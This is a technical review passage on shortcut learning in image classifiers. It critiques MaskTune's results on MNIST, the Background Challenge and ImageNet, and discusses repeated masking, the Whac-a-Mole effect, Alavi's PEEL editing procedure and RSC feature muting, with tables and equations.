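Random windows are an easy control to beat, though. If every window size and position is equally likely, a random window covers the corner pixel in only about one image in 400. Nearly all the squares therefore stayed visible, and the windows mostly hid parts of the digit or empty background. The comparison shows that a mask has to cover the shortcut, but it is weak evidence of how well heat maps would find a less obvious one.

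The square also suits the method unusually well because it is small, never moves, and does not overlap the digit. MNIST digits have a black background, so setting the square to zero turns it into ordinary background, unless the software has already shifted the pixel values. A feature such as the forest behind a bird has few of these advantages.

### Objects on changed backgrounds

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, built a more realistic test called the Background Challenge. They grouped ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, vehicle and insect, cut out the objects with segmentation software and placed them on other backgrounds. Networks they trained on backgrounds alone reached about 40–50% accuracy on the unaltered pictures, compared with 11% for guessing, so the background is a real shortcut in these photographs.

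The table sets MaskTune's scores beside the baseline that Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues chose. Both networks are ResNet-50s.

| Test set | What the pictures show | Baseline | MaskTune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Unaltered photographs | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Only-FG | The object on black | 85.6% | 88.1% |
| Mixed-same | The object on a background from its own class | 89.8% | 91.1% |
| Mixed-rand | The object on a background from a random class | 75.6% | 78.6% |

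Mixed-same and Mixed-rand contain the same rough edges from cutting and pasting, so the gap in a network's accuracy between the two sets measures how much the network depends on a matching background. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) makes the comparison stricter by pairing images from the two sets that show the same object in the same position.

MaskTune narrowed the gap between Mixed-same and Mixed-rand accuracy from 14.2 points to 12.5. A network that loses that much accuracy when the background stops matching still relies on the background a good deal, though Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues conclude that it does not rely on it much. Not all of the 3.0-point gain on Mixed-rand comes from ignoring backgrounds, since accuracy also rose by 1.3 points on Mixed-same, where the background still helps.

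Contrastive Input Morphing did better on this measure, with 81.1% on Mixed-rand and 89.8% on Mixed-same, a gap of 8.7 points. Asgari Taghanaki had introduced the method with other colleagues in *Robust Representation Learning via Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2021). It trains an additional network to transform each picture so that less irrelevant content remains. The network learns by comparing the transformed picture with others from the same class and from competing classes.

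Someone who knows that the background is the shortcut can close the gap completely by training on images with random backgrounds. A network that Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues trained this way scored 71.3% on Mixed-same and 71.5% on Mixed-rand. However, it scored 73.2% on unaltered images, compared with 86.0% for a network trained on unaltered images. MaskTune lost only 0.7 points on unaltered images, but removed much less of the dependence on the background.

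It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from masking. The baseline scores closely match those of a network that Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues trained only on pictures from the nine classes. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues started from a network pretrained on all of ImageNet, and such networks tend to depend less on backgrounds. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues measured a gap of only 6.0 points for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and could not fully explain why it was so small. Comparing $m_{\text{initial}}$ with $m_{\text{final}}$ would isolate the effect of masking, but the published results do not include $m_{\text{initial}}$.

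MaskTune's gain on Only-FG may also come from handling blank areas better, because it has just trained on images with zeroed regions and Only-FG images surround the object with black. The baseline figure is also uncertain, since *Noise or Signal* reports 84.1% for its network, not 85.6%.

### ImageNet, where nobody has named a shortcut

In the digit and background tests, the experimenters knew what the shortcut was. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues also ran MaskTune on all 1,000 ImageNet classes to test whether it does harm when nobody knows if there is a shortcut. Overall accuracy fell slightly, from 78.9% to 78.2%, but accuracy on some classes rose sharply, and they name four of these.

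| Class | ERM | MaskTune |
|---|---|---|
| Projectile, missile | 25% | 80% |
| Crane | 44% | 82% |
| Skunk | 49% | 69% |
| Coffeepot | 48% | 64% |

The paper names no class that lost accuracy, although some must have. If all classes are the same size, an average fall of 0.65 points means a net loss of about 650 points across the 1,000 classes. The four classes in the table gained 129, so the other 996 lost nearly 780 in total. That could be less than a point in each class, or 30 points in 26 classes and none in the rest, and the difference matters to anyone deciding whether to use the method.

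The single-class accuracies of 25%, 49% and 69% are also puzzling. ImageNet's standard validation set has 50 images per class, so accuracy on a class from a single run must be a multiple of 2%. The paper does not explain how these figures were calculated.

The largest gain, on ImageNet's "projectile, missile" class, may not be an improvement. ImageNet also has a class called "missile", and *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) lists the two as essentially duplicates. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), a study of the mistakes that remain on ImageNet, counts them as one class. A network that switched from predicting "missile" to predicting "projectile, missile" would gain many points on the second class and lose a similar number on the first, without recognising missiles any better. The accuracy for "missile" before and after masking would show whether this happened. "Crane" is also ambiguous,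 since ImageNet uses the name for both a bird and a machine, as *NamedMask* (2022) notes, and Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues do not say which one improved.

Such switches do occur when training hides parts of pictures. In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) studied random cropping, which trains a network on random portions of each picture. Moving from mild to strong cropping raised average ImageNet accuracy from 74.7% to 76.8%, but accuracy on the 50 worst-affected classes fell from 59.1% to 53.9%. In near-identical pairs such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", accuracy often rose for one class as it fell for the other. Much of the apparent loss disappeared when the researchers accepted any label that correctly described the picture.

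Cropping training images can make a network confuse related classes. A crop of a picture labelled "academic gown" may contain only the mortarboard, the flat cap worn with the gown, so the network learns to label a mortarboard alone as "academic gown". A mask that covers the gown and leaves the cap would teach the same mistake. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues recommend counting, for each class, both the pictures that the network misses and the pictures from other classes that it wrongly assigns to it. Comparing these counts for $m_{\text{initial}}$ and $m_{\text{final}}$ would show where MaskTune improved one class but made a similar class worse.

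Overall accuracy fell only slightly, which shows that one epoch on masked images leaves a large classifier mostly intact. This result can't show whether the classifier became more robust, because ImageNet's test images come from much the same sources as its training images, so shortcuts that work on one set usually work on the other. Testing the same two networks on something like Mixed-rand would be more informative.

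MaskTune may also help less on ordinary data. *Decompose-and-Compose* (2024) reports that ERM networks attend mostly to the parts of an image that best predict the label across the dataset, and that in most realistic datasets those parts belong to the object. It criticises MaskTune for assuming that the parts a network uses most are misleading. This is not quite fair, since Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues say that they hide the dominant feature whether or not it is a shortcut, and expect the network to find a second core feature, such as the cow's skin once its head is hidden. That works if enough of the cow remains visible, but a mask can cover up to a fifth of the heat map, which is enough to hide a small or distant animal completely and leave only the field to learn from.

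A person could prevent this by checking the heat maps. Lee, Payani and Chau (2024), in *Effective Guidance for Model Attention with Simple Yes-no Annotations*, showed each map to two people and, for the Background Challenge, asked whether the heat lay mainly on the object. They then fine-tuned the network with an extra penalty on its new heat map $M'$, which depends on the old map $M$ and the two answers:

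$$\text{both yes:} \;\; \sum_{i,j} M'_{ij}\,(1 - M_{ij}) \qquad\qquad \text{both no:} \;\; \sum_{i,j} M'_{ij}\,M_{ij}$$

If both people answer yes, the method penalises heat outside the region the network already used. If both answer no, it penalises heat inside that region, and if they disagree, it applies no penalty. They need to know what the object looks like, but not what the shortcut is. Lee and colleagues report better results than 12 other methods, including MaskTune, across three datasets. On the Background Challenge, answers for about a tenth of the training pictures were enough.

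## Repeated rounds when there are several shortcuts

One round of masking hides one dominant feature, such as the background. If the network then relies on a second shortcut, such as a watermark, it still has not learned the core feature. The natural response is to find the new dominant feature, mask it too, and train again.

This idea is older than MaskTune. In 2017 Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez described a procedure called "find another explanation" in *Right for the Right Reasons*. They measured what a model uses by its input gradients, which give the change in the output when an input value changes slightly. After training a first model, they marked the input values with the largest gradients in each training example. They then trained a second model with a penalty on its gradients at the marked places. Leaving out ordinary weight decay, the loss is

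$$\sum_n \ell(x_n, y_n; \theta) \;+\; \lambda \sum_n \sum_d \left( A_{nd}\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_k \log \hat{y}_{nk} \right)^2$$

Here $A_{nd}$ is 1 if value $d$ of example $n$ is marked and 0 otherwise, and $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$. The marks build up from round to round, so a third model has to avoid everything the first two used. On small grids of coloured squares, where either of two rules gave the label, the first two models each found one rule and the third had low accuracy.

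The gradient-penalty procedure produces several models, and a domain expert can choose the one that relies on the most sensible features. MaskTune produces a single model, so no one has to choose. It also removes the marked values from the input, while the gradient penalty only discourages the model from responding to small changes in them.

### Two coloured patches

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues tested repeated masking in one experiment, on handwritten digits with two coloured patches as shortcuts. They compared an accumulated version, in which each round adds its masks to those from earlier rounds, with a fresh version, in which each round applies its masks to the raw images, without the earlier masks.

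| Rounds | Accumulated, biased test set | Accumulated, original test set | Fresh, biased test set | Fresh, original test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.7% | 59.9% | 28.1% | 64.4% |
| 2 | 97.0% | 98.6% | 30.7% | 62.1% |
| 3 | 98.9% | 99.0% | 24.9% | 58.8% |

One round of masking improved only a little on ERM, which scored 18.6% on the biased test set. With a single blue square as the shortcut, one round had reached 98.3%. Adding a second shortcut removed nearly all of that benefit, but a second round of accumulated masking restored it.

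Both versions follow the same procedure in the first round, because there are no earlier masks to keep. Their first-round scores of 24.7% and 28.1% therefore differ only by chance, and the 28.1% score had a standard deviation of 11.4 points across runs. The fresh version's later scores are well within that range, so there is no sign that it made progress.

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues do not explain why fresh masks fail, but it is probably because they uncover shortcuts the network has already learned. Suppose the first network relies on patch A. Round 1 hides A, and the network learns to use patch B. The new heat maps then highlight B, so fresh masks hide B but uncover A, which the network can still use. It can classify the masked images confidently from A, so they produce almost no gradient for learning the digit's shape. Accumulated masks hide both patches and leave only the digit to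 learn from.

Accumulating masks also raises the limit on how much of an image MaskTune can hide. One mask covers at most a fifth of the heat map, so three rounds can cover up to three fifths. That should help with a forest that fills most of the picture, but it also makes the masks more likely to cover a small animal completely. In the digit experiment, the dominant feature after two rounds was presumably the digit itself, so the third round probably hid some of its strokes. Accuracy did not suffer, since a digit is usually recognisable from what remains, but other core features may be harder to recognise when partly hidden.

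The procedure therefore needs a stopping rule. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues suggest watching training accuracy and stopping when the network can no longer fit the masked images, because no useful features are left. But by then the masks have hidden the core feature along with the shortcuts, so the rule gives the maximum number of rounds rather than the best number. It is also hard to apply because a large network may keep fitting the images by memorising them, and one short epoch at a low learning rate may be too little to fit a feature that is still there. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues used a single round in all their other experiments to save running time, so the two-patch test is their only evidence for repeated masking.

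### The Whac-a-Mole effect

Stopping too early also has a drawback. In *A Whac-a-Mole Dilemma* (2023), Li and colleagues reported that reducing a network's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on another.

UrbanCars is a dataset with two shortcuts, built to study this problem. Each image shows a car on a background with a second object beside it, and the model must classify the car as urban or country. In training, the background and the object each match the car type in 95% of images. Matching objects include things such as a fire hydrant for urban cars and a cow for country cars. The test set contains every combination of car, background and object type equally often.

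In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) rebuilt the dataset and trained several methods on it, including JTT, which gives extra weight to examples that an early network gets wrong. The table shows the published gaps converted into accuracies. The first row weights the combinations by how often they occur in training.

| Test images | ERM | JTT |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed as in training | 98.5% | 92.2% |
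| Only the background misleads | 90.2% | 91.0% |
| Only the object misleads | 88.4% | 75.8% |
| Both mislead | 37.1% | 75.7% |

Researchers usually report UrbanCars results as gaps below accuracy on the training mixture, which is the first row. JTT nearly closed the background gap, from 8.3 points to 1.2, but widened the object gap from 10.1 points to 16.4. The background gap shrank mainly because accuracy on the training mixture fell; accuracy on images where only the background misleads rose by less than a point. Accuracy fell by 12.6 points where only the object misleads, and rose by a large amount where both shortcuts mislead. These are averages over three runs, and JTT's object gap varied by 4.7 points between them.

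### An additive rule for several shortcuts

Alavi gives a mathematical account of the effect in a single-author preprint. Alavi states that AI tools helped develop the theory, draft the proofs and design the experiments. A separate AI review and numerical simulations then checked the proofs.

The theory concerns a linear classifier whose input contains one core feature and several shortcuts, all independent of one another once the label is fixed. Each has a *salience*, which measures how much it contributes to the trained classifier's decision. For ordinary logistic regression with unlimited data, a feature that agrees with the label with probability $\rho$ has salience

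$$s = \log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

A shortcut that is right 88% of the time has a salience of about 2, and one that is right half the time has a salience of 0. Alavi calls a shortcut *covered* if every training image carries a random value of it, so that it no longer predicts the label. Covered shortcuts drop out of the decision. For a group of inputs with an intact core feature, the margin is

$$M = s_{\text{core}} \;+ \sum_{\substack{\text{uncovered,}\\ \text{helpful}}} s_j \;- \sum_{\substack{\text{uncovered,}\\ \text{misleading}}} s_j$$

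and the classifier is right exactly when $M$ is above zero. The same rule holds for a classifier that separates noiseless data with the widest possible margin, except that salience is then the square of the feature's size.

For example, a dataset might have a core feature with salience 1, a background with salience 2 and a watermark with salience 1.5. In the logistic case, these features predict the label correctly about 73%, 88% and 82% of the time.

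| What misleads | Nothing covered | Background covered | Both covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 + 2 + 1.5 = 4.5 | 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 | 1 |
| Only the background | 1 − 2 + 1.5 = 0.5 | 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 | 1 |
| Only the watermark | 1 + 2 − 1.5 = 1.5 | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 − 2 − 1.5 = −2.5 | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | 1 |

When only the watermark misleads, the original classifier is correct with a margin of 1.5, because the background outweighs the watermark. Covering the background lowers the margin to −0.5 and makes the answer wrong, even though the classifier gives the watermark the same weight as before.

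Over the same step, the worst group's margin rises from −2.5 to −0.5. Alavi proves that covering another shortcut always raises this lowest margin, so worst-group accuracy can never fall, though it may not rise. In the example, it is zero before and after the first round, while the number of groups that the classifier gets right drops from three to two. Stopping there would leave the classifier worse than before, but after the second round it gets every group right.

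Covering every shortcut isn't always necessary. The classifier is right in every group once the core's salience exceeds the combined salience of the uncovered shortcuts. If the core's salience were 1.8, covering the background would be enough, because the remaining shortcut salience would be 1.5, but covering only the watermark would not. Starting with the most salient shortcut therefore takes the fewest rounds.

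In simulations with 100,000 examples, the rule disagreed with the fitted classifier in 0.39% of cases, all of them near ties. However, when Alavi edited only half of the training inputs, the covered shortcuts kept some of their weight, and only 35% of the predicted losses occurred. Heat-map masks often miss part of a shortcut, so repeated masking is likely to resemble the half-edited case.

### PEEL: editing instead of hiding

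Alavi turns the theory into a training procedure called PEEL, for Propose–Edit–Evaluate–Learn. Instead of blanking out a region, PEEL changes a suspected shortcut into another realistic value, for example by moving a bird from a forest to a lake. This also works on features spread over the whole picture, such as a colour tint. In return, someone has to supply a list of possible edits. The loop runs as follows:

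1. Train a network by ERM.
2. Apply each candidate edit to held-out images, and let an automatic validator reject edits that seem to change what the label refers to.
3. Measure the average size of the change in the network's margin for each type of edit. Compare it with the change from harmless "null" edits such as flipping or cropping the image, and keep the types that have a significantly larger effect.
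4. Audit a sample of the accepted edits of each remaining type, and discard the type if too many of them altered the core feature.
5. Add the remaining types to a bank, and retrain the network on images edited with everything in the bank.
6. Repeat until no new type passes the test in step 3.

The bank plays the same part as accumulated masks, since every shortcut that an earlier round found stays covered. The retraining loss for an image $x$ and its edited version $Tx$ is

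$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f(Tx),\, y\big) + \mu\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid Tx)\big)$$

where the first term is the cross-entropy on the edited image and the second penalises any difference between the predictions for the two versions.

In the linear model, the test in step 3 ranks shortcuts by salience. A random edit changes a two-valued shortcut half the time, and each change moves the margin by twice the salience, so the average movement equals the salience. Covering one shortcut leaves the order of the others unchanged.

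A simpler test would check whether any edit changes the network's prediction, but it can stop too early when several shortcuts support the same prediction. Suppose the core has salience 1 and two shortcuts have 0.8 each. When all three agree, the margin is 2.6. Reversing only one shortcut reduces it to 1.0, so the prediction stays the same and the test detects neither shortcut. Reversing both gives −0.6, which makes the prediction wrong. PEEL's test detects both shortcuts because each edit changes the margin, even when the prediction stays the same.

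How well the test works depends on the null edits. When Alavi used slight brightness changes and blurring as null edits in one set of experiments, the test also flagged 10 of 30 placebo edits, such as exchanging one forest for another, and 9 of 28 edits to shortcuts the network had already learned to ignore. Adding the placebos to the null edits removed both kinds of false alarm, although Alavi chose this fix after seeing the results.

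### Tests with four and eight shortcuts

Alavi first tried PEEL on small photographs of cats and dogs with four added shortcuts: a corner patch, a tint, a border and a faint pattern of stripes. Each matched the label 95% of the time. A ResNet-18 trained by ERM was 99.2% accurate on images like its training data but 0.0% accurate on the worst of the 16 groups. Alavi then trained five networks for each combination of covered shortcuts.

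Covering one more shortcut raised the worst group's margin in all 32 possible steps. Of 512 changes in individual groups' accuracy, 72.5% were statistically significant, and the additive rule correctly predicted the direction of 97.6% of those. Covering a helpful shortcut while a misleading one remained lowered a group's accuracy by 32.7 points on average, so the Whac-a-Mole effect can be large in a deep network.

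The rule failed in one respect. Covering a helpful shortcut should make no difference once every misleading one is covered, but it lowered accuracy by 8.5 points. Alavi attributes the drop to animals that the network could not recognise by shape and had labelled correctly with the help of the shortcuts.

PEEL found all four shortcuts in every run and reached 71.3% worst-group accuracy. Its accuracy on images like the training data was 73.4%, almost 26 points below ERM. A network with no shortcuts available reaches about 73% on this task, so PEEL came close to the accuracy the core feature allows. But it would be a much worse classifier than ERM for images that still contain reliable shortcuts.

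With eight shortcuts, the simpler test based on changed predictions found none of them in three runs out of five, while PEEL's margin test found all eight. Alavi also ran PEEL with edits for only the first four shortcuts. Accuracy then fell by an average of 42.4 points on groups where only the other four were misleading, and none of these groups improved significantly. Learning to ignore some shortcuts did not teach the network to ignore others, and a shortcut missing from the list of edits can reduce accuracy more after PEEL than before it.

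### Waterbirds with a watermark

A second test uses Waterbirds-2S, a version of the Waterbirds photographs in which 95% of the training birds appear on a matching background and a faint watermark agrees with the label 90% of the time. A ResNet-50 trained by ERM relied on both, with a measured salience of 4.4 for the background and 2.6 for the watermark. The table gives the model's accuracy before and after Alavi covered one of the two shortcuts.

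| Shortcut covered | Only the other shortcut misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 97.3% → 93.5% | 66.5% → 93.4% |
| Watermark | 91.9% → 86.2% | 66.5% → 85.8% |

Both rows show the Whac-a-Mole effect, but the losses of 3.8 and 5.7 points are small compared with the gains. The two final accuracies in each row are also almost equal. The additive rule implies this, because the two groups differ only in the covered shortcut, which no longer affects the decision.

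Worst-group accuracy was 98.2% with both shortcuts covered, and PEEL also reached that. On UrbanCars, PEEL reached 94.1%, compared with 20.0% for ERM, and all three gaps were within about two points of zero. On ordinary Waterbirds, it reached 94.0%, compared with 74.1%.

These results are strong, but finding the shortcuts was easy because PEEL chose from a very short list of candidate edits that contained the true shortcuts and one deliberately harmful edit. PEEL needed no group labels, but whoever wrote the list already knew the shortcuts. MaskTune needs less prior knowledge because it uses heat maps instead of a list.

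PEEL also produces a statistical upper bound on the network's error under the edits in its bank. On Waterbirds-2S the bound was 7.8–8.9%, while the measured error was 1.6–1.8%. The bound covers only one edit at a time, so it gives no guarantee for images in which several shortcuts are misleading at once.

### Edits that change the core feature

An edit can also go wrong by altering the bird while the old label stays in place. If the validator accepts it, training then teaches the network that the core feature is unreliable. In Alavi's logistic model, the share of such edits must stay below

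$$\delta^* = \frac{p - \sigma(R)}{2p - 1}$$

for every group to come out right. Here $p$ is the probability that the core agrees with the label, $R$ is the total salience of the uncovered shortcuts, and $\sigma$ converts salience back into a probability. If the core is right 95% of the time and one shortcut that is right 90% of the time remains uncovered, the limit is (0.95 − 0.90)/0.90, or about 5.6%. With every shortcut covered, it is 50%. Bad edits are therefore most dangerous in the early rounds, when other shortcuts are still available.

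The experiments broadly agree. Alavi added edits to Waterbirds-2S that replaced the bird with a bird of the other class. When only the background was covered, a 5% share of these edits lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. Networks tolerated a larger share of these edits when both shortcuts were covered.

The limits calculated beforehand, 10% with the background covered and 50% with both, were too high. Alavi then adjusted the theory to account for only 21% of the birds being waterbirds, which gave limits of 3% and 21%. These fit the results better, but Alavi calculated them after seeing the results. On the cats and dogs, accuracy fell gradually as the share of bad edits rose, without the sharp threshold that the linear theory predicts.

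The second term of PEEL's loss makes bad edits more harmful, because it also pushes the network to give the same answer for two different birds. At a 10% share with both shortcuts covered, worst-group accuracy was 85.9% with the term and 96.9% without it.

The audit keeps such edits out of training. PEEL examines 50 accepted edits of each type and calculates an upper limit on the share that are bad. Finding none in 50 gives a limit of 5.8%, which is below the 15% that PEEL allows. On Waterbirds-2S all 50 bird swaps were bad, so PEEL discarded them. Without the audit, worst-group accuracy was 85.6% instead of 98.2%. Alavi had composed the images from separate layers and could check exactly what each edit had changed, an advantage the audit would lack in practice.

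MaskTune has no comparable check. Covering the bird with a mask does less harm than swapping it, because a missing bird is not evidence for the wrong class. But after several rounds, the accumulated masks may leave only the background to learn from.

### Exact and generated edits

Exact edits require the separate layers of an image or an outline of the object. For other cases, Alavi developed MD-PEEL, which uses the network's mistakes to propose edits. It compares the images that the network gets wrong, or nearly wrong, with those it classifies most confidently. AI models describe the differences and turn them into hypotheses, such as that "a seaside setting" is more common in one set. MD-PEEL then either matches each hypothesis to an exact edit from the benchmark's library or has an image generator repaint part of the picture.

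Spawrious is a set of dog pictures in which each breed appears in particular places during training. Its two versions, one-to-one and many-to-many, differ in how breeds and places pair up. The table gives worst-group accuracy for both.

| Dataset | ERM | Exact edits | Generated edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-2S | 66.5% | 98.0% | 78.9% |
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 93.5% | 80.0% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 94.1% | 72.0% |
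| Spawrious, one-to-one | 55.1% | Not available | 73.2% |
| Spawrious, many-to-many | 34.1% | Not available | 46.5% |
| CelebA | 44.8% | Not available | 42.8% |

Both versions start from the same kind of hypotheses, so most of the difference on the first three datasets comes from the quality of the edits. Edits can fail by altering the object. In an early trial where the generator could redraw the whole picture, this happened in 75–81% of cases, and the validator still accepted many of the results. Alavi then protected the object with an automatic outline, which reduced the rate to at most 0.3% of edits.

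The remaining problem is that many edits do not change the shortcut. Only 14–43% of the accepted test edits changed the background from one type to the other, though some were not meant to. None of the three generators that Alavi tried could reliably add or remove the watermark. In terms of the additive rule, the edits covered the shortcuts only partly, so the shortcuts kept some of their weight.

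MD-PEEL failed only on CelebA. A photograph of a face has no separate layer for gender, so no exact edit exists. In the first of three runs, MD-PEEL correctly flagged gender as a possible shortcut, but the audit rejected the direct edit because it often changed the hair colour or the person. With only the edits for beards and a sports stadium left, worst-group accuracy fell to 35.0%. Alavi suspects that the beard edits disturbed the hair, but did not test this. In the other two runs the audit rejected every edit, so the procedure returned the ERM network unchanged. The shortcut and the core feature overlap in CelebA, which also makes it difficult for masks.

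Alavi also tried working without a list or hypotheses, by training a second network to find edits that change the classifier's predictions. This method never beat ERM by more than chance could explain. On the cat and dog images, the second network learned to paint over most of the picture, and the validator accepted about three quarters of these edits. With a perfect validator, the network found almost nothing to edit.

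### Repeated suppression in a trained network

Rounds can also take place after training, without changing the network's weights. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, using classifiers for which they knew the attribute behind the shortcut, such as gender in CelebA. Their "shortcut groups" are recurring patterns of where that attribute shows up in the images, so the study is about one shortcut that appears in different places, whereas UrbanCars has two separate shortcuts.

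They compared the heat maps of three networks: the classifier under examination, a balanced network trained on balanced data, and an attribute network trained to predict the attribute. Places where the classifier's map resembles the attribute network's, after allowing for what both share with the balanced network, count as shortcut evidence. Places where it resembles the balanced network's, after allowing for the attribute network's, count as task evidence. They then sorted the images into eight recurring patterns and averaged the maps for each pattern.

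In the first round, they multiplied the network's internal features at each image position $i$ by

$$\gamma_i = (1 - a_i)(1 + b_i)$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the strengths of the shortcut and task evidence there, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They then recalculated the maps and suppressed the remaining shortcut evidence, for five rounds in all. Each round's factors multiply the earlier ones, so the suppression accumulates like MaskTune's more successful masks.

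The table gives the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups, in percentage points, for vision transformers. The last column is for the network trained on balanced data.

| Dataset | Before | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | Balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (faces) | 23.7 | 19.7 | 13.9 | 7 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 36.9 | 24.1 | 16.6 | 10 |
| Waterbirds | 41.6 | 31.9 | 23.9 | 6 |
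| Camelyon17 (tissue samples) | 31.6 | 28.5 | 25.0 | 11 |
| ISIC2019 (skin lesions) | 38.2 | 30.8 | 31.7 | 14 |

Further rounds reduced the gap on four of the five datasets, and overall accuracy improved or stayed within half a point of the original. But the procedure needs attribute labels and a network trained on balanced data, and that network already has a much smaller gap in every case. The procedure's practical use is to examine or adjust a classifier that nobody can retrain.

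When Achara and colleagues used each image's own maps instead of the averages, five rounds reduced the gap by less than one round had on every dataset except CheXpert. On CelebA, the reduction was 3.1 points after one round and 1.1 after five. MaskTune also builds its masks from single images, so errors in individual heat maps could limit what it gains from further rounds.

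## Suppressing features inside the network

Achara and colleagues suppressed internal features in a network after it was trained. Other methods suppress them during training, so that later updates can compensate for the loss. Suppressing internal features may help where masking pixels fails. In CelebA, hair style and hair colour occupy the same pixels, but a network may represent them in different internal units, in which case a method could suppress one without the other.

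### Muting units at every training step

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Challenging Improves Cross-Domain Generalization*, introduced Representation Self-Challenging (RSC). Unlike MaskTune, RSC makes a new mask at every training step, and it masks the activations of the last convolutional layer instead of the picture. Write $z$ for these activations and $s_y(z)$ for the score that the remaining layers give to the true class $y$. Each step has four parts:

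1. Compute how sensitive the true-class score is to each activation: $g = \partial s_y / \partial z$.
2. Find the threshold $q_p$ that only the top $p$ percent of these gradients reach, and build a mask with $m_i = 0$ if $g_i \ge q_p$ and $m_i = 1$ otherwise.
3. Mute the selected activations: $\tilde z = z \odot m$.
4. Compute the cross-entropy loss from $\tilde z$ and update the whole network, including the layers below the mask.

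An invented example with six units shows the effect. Here $p$ is 33.3, so RSC mutes two units. There are two classes, and the incorrect one always scores 0, so the margin equals the true-class score.

| Unit | Activation | Gradient | Contribution to the score | After muting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 0 (muted) |
| 2 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 (muted) |
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
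| 5 | 1 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total | | | 5.1 | 1.5 |

With a margin of 5.1, this image's gradient is scaled by 0.006. Muting lowers the margin to 1.5 and raises the scaling factor to 0.18, about thirty times as much. This larger gradient goes to the units that are still active. The final-layer weights on units 1 and 3 do not change in this step, because a unit with zero activation passes no gradient to them, so the network does not directly unlearn its dominant feature in that layer.

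Unit 3 was already silent, so muting it had no effect. RSC ranks units by sensitivity alone, whereas xGrad-CAM also accounts for how strongly a unit responded. Ranking by contribution would have muted units 1 and 4 and lowered the score to 0.5.

RSC also always uses the true class to choose which features to mute. On an image that the network gets wrong, this can pick out the core feature, as a heat map for the true label can, so RSC may mute the bird and leave the forest in place. Few such images come up in MaskTune, but RSC works throughout training, when errors are more common.

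### Cells, channels and the choice of *p*

In practice RSC mutes whole blocks of units. In a ResNet-18, the last convolutional layer produces a grid of 7 × 7 cells with 512 channels. The spatial variant averages the gradients over the channels and mutes every channel in the cells with the highest averages. The channel variant averages over the cells and mutes whole channels. With $p$ at a third, RSC mutes about 16 cells or 170 channels. The final version picks one of the two variants at random and applies it to only a third of the images in each batch. Choosing the images with the highest loss worked slightly better than choosing them at random.

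The spatial variant does not work as the paper describes it. Schmidt (2021), in *Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification*, pointed out that networks such as ResNet-18 average each channel over the grid before classifying. This makes the gradients the same in all 49 cells, as in ResNet-50, so there is no top third to select. The published code avoids this by taking gradients from the previous layer and shrinking the grid to match.

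RSC doesn't keep its earlier masks, so it resembles the fresh version of repeated masking, which failed on digits with two coloured patches. RSC may avoid this failure because it mutes a third of the cells at once, which can cover several shortcuts.

Choosing $p$ involves the same trade-off as choosing MaskTune's threshold. Huang and colleagues measured it on PACS, which contains pictures of seven kinds of things, such as dogs, guitars and houses, in four styles: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. They trained on three styles and tested on the fourth. These results are for the spatial variant with half of each batch masked.

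| Share muted | Photographs | Sketches | Average of all four styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 96.3% | 70.6% | 79.9% |
| 13.7% | 96.4% | 77.1% | 82.8% |
| 20.0% | 96.3% | 77.8% | 83.2% |
| 25.0% | 96.1% | 78.1% | 83.5% |
| 33.3% | 95.8% | 78.9% | 84.0% |
| 50.0% | 95.6% | 77.6% | 82.9% |
| 66.7% | 95.2% | 76.2% | 82.0% |

Accuracy on photographs falls steadily as $p$ rises, while accuracy on sketches peaks when $p$ is a third. Every setting beats the baseline on average, so the method does not depend on an exact value of $p$.

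### What the theory of RSC assumes

Huang and colleagues offer two theoretical results, both for the layers above the mask, with the features $z$ treated as fixed. The first states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$L(\hat\theta; S) - L(\theta^\star; D) \;\le\; \big(2\xi(p)+1\big)\sqrt{\frac{2\big(\log 2|\Theta| + \log (2/\delta)\big)}{n}}$$

Here $L(\hat\theta; S)$ is the trained classifier's error in the training domain $S$, $L(\theta^\star; D)$ is the best classifier's error in a new domain $D$, $n$ is the number of training examples and $|\Theta|$ is the number of possible classifiers. The term $\xi(p)$ limits how much muting can change the best classifier's error.

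As printed, the inequality does not include the trained classifier's error in the new domain, so a classifier that relied entirely on a shortcut and made no mistakes in training would satisfy it. The proof is meant to establish a stronger claim, which compares the same classifier's error in both domains, but it needs strong assumptions. One classifier must be the best in every domain, and the features outside the core must cancel out when averaged over all the domains of interest.

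The second result concerns the gap $\Gamma$ between the loss with muting and the loss without it. If $\gamma_t > 1$ is the ratio of the two losses at step $t$, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\tilde g$ the gradient of the muted loss, then

$$\Gamma_{t+1} = \Gamma_t - \left(1 - \frac{1}{\gamma_t}\right)\eta\,\lVert \tilde g \rVert^2$$

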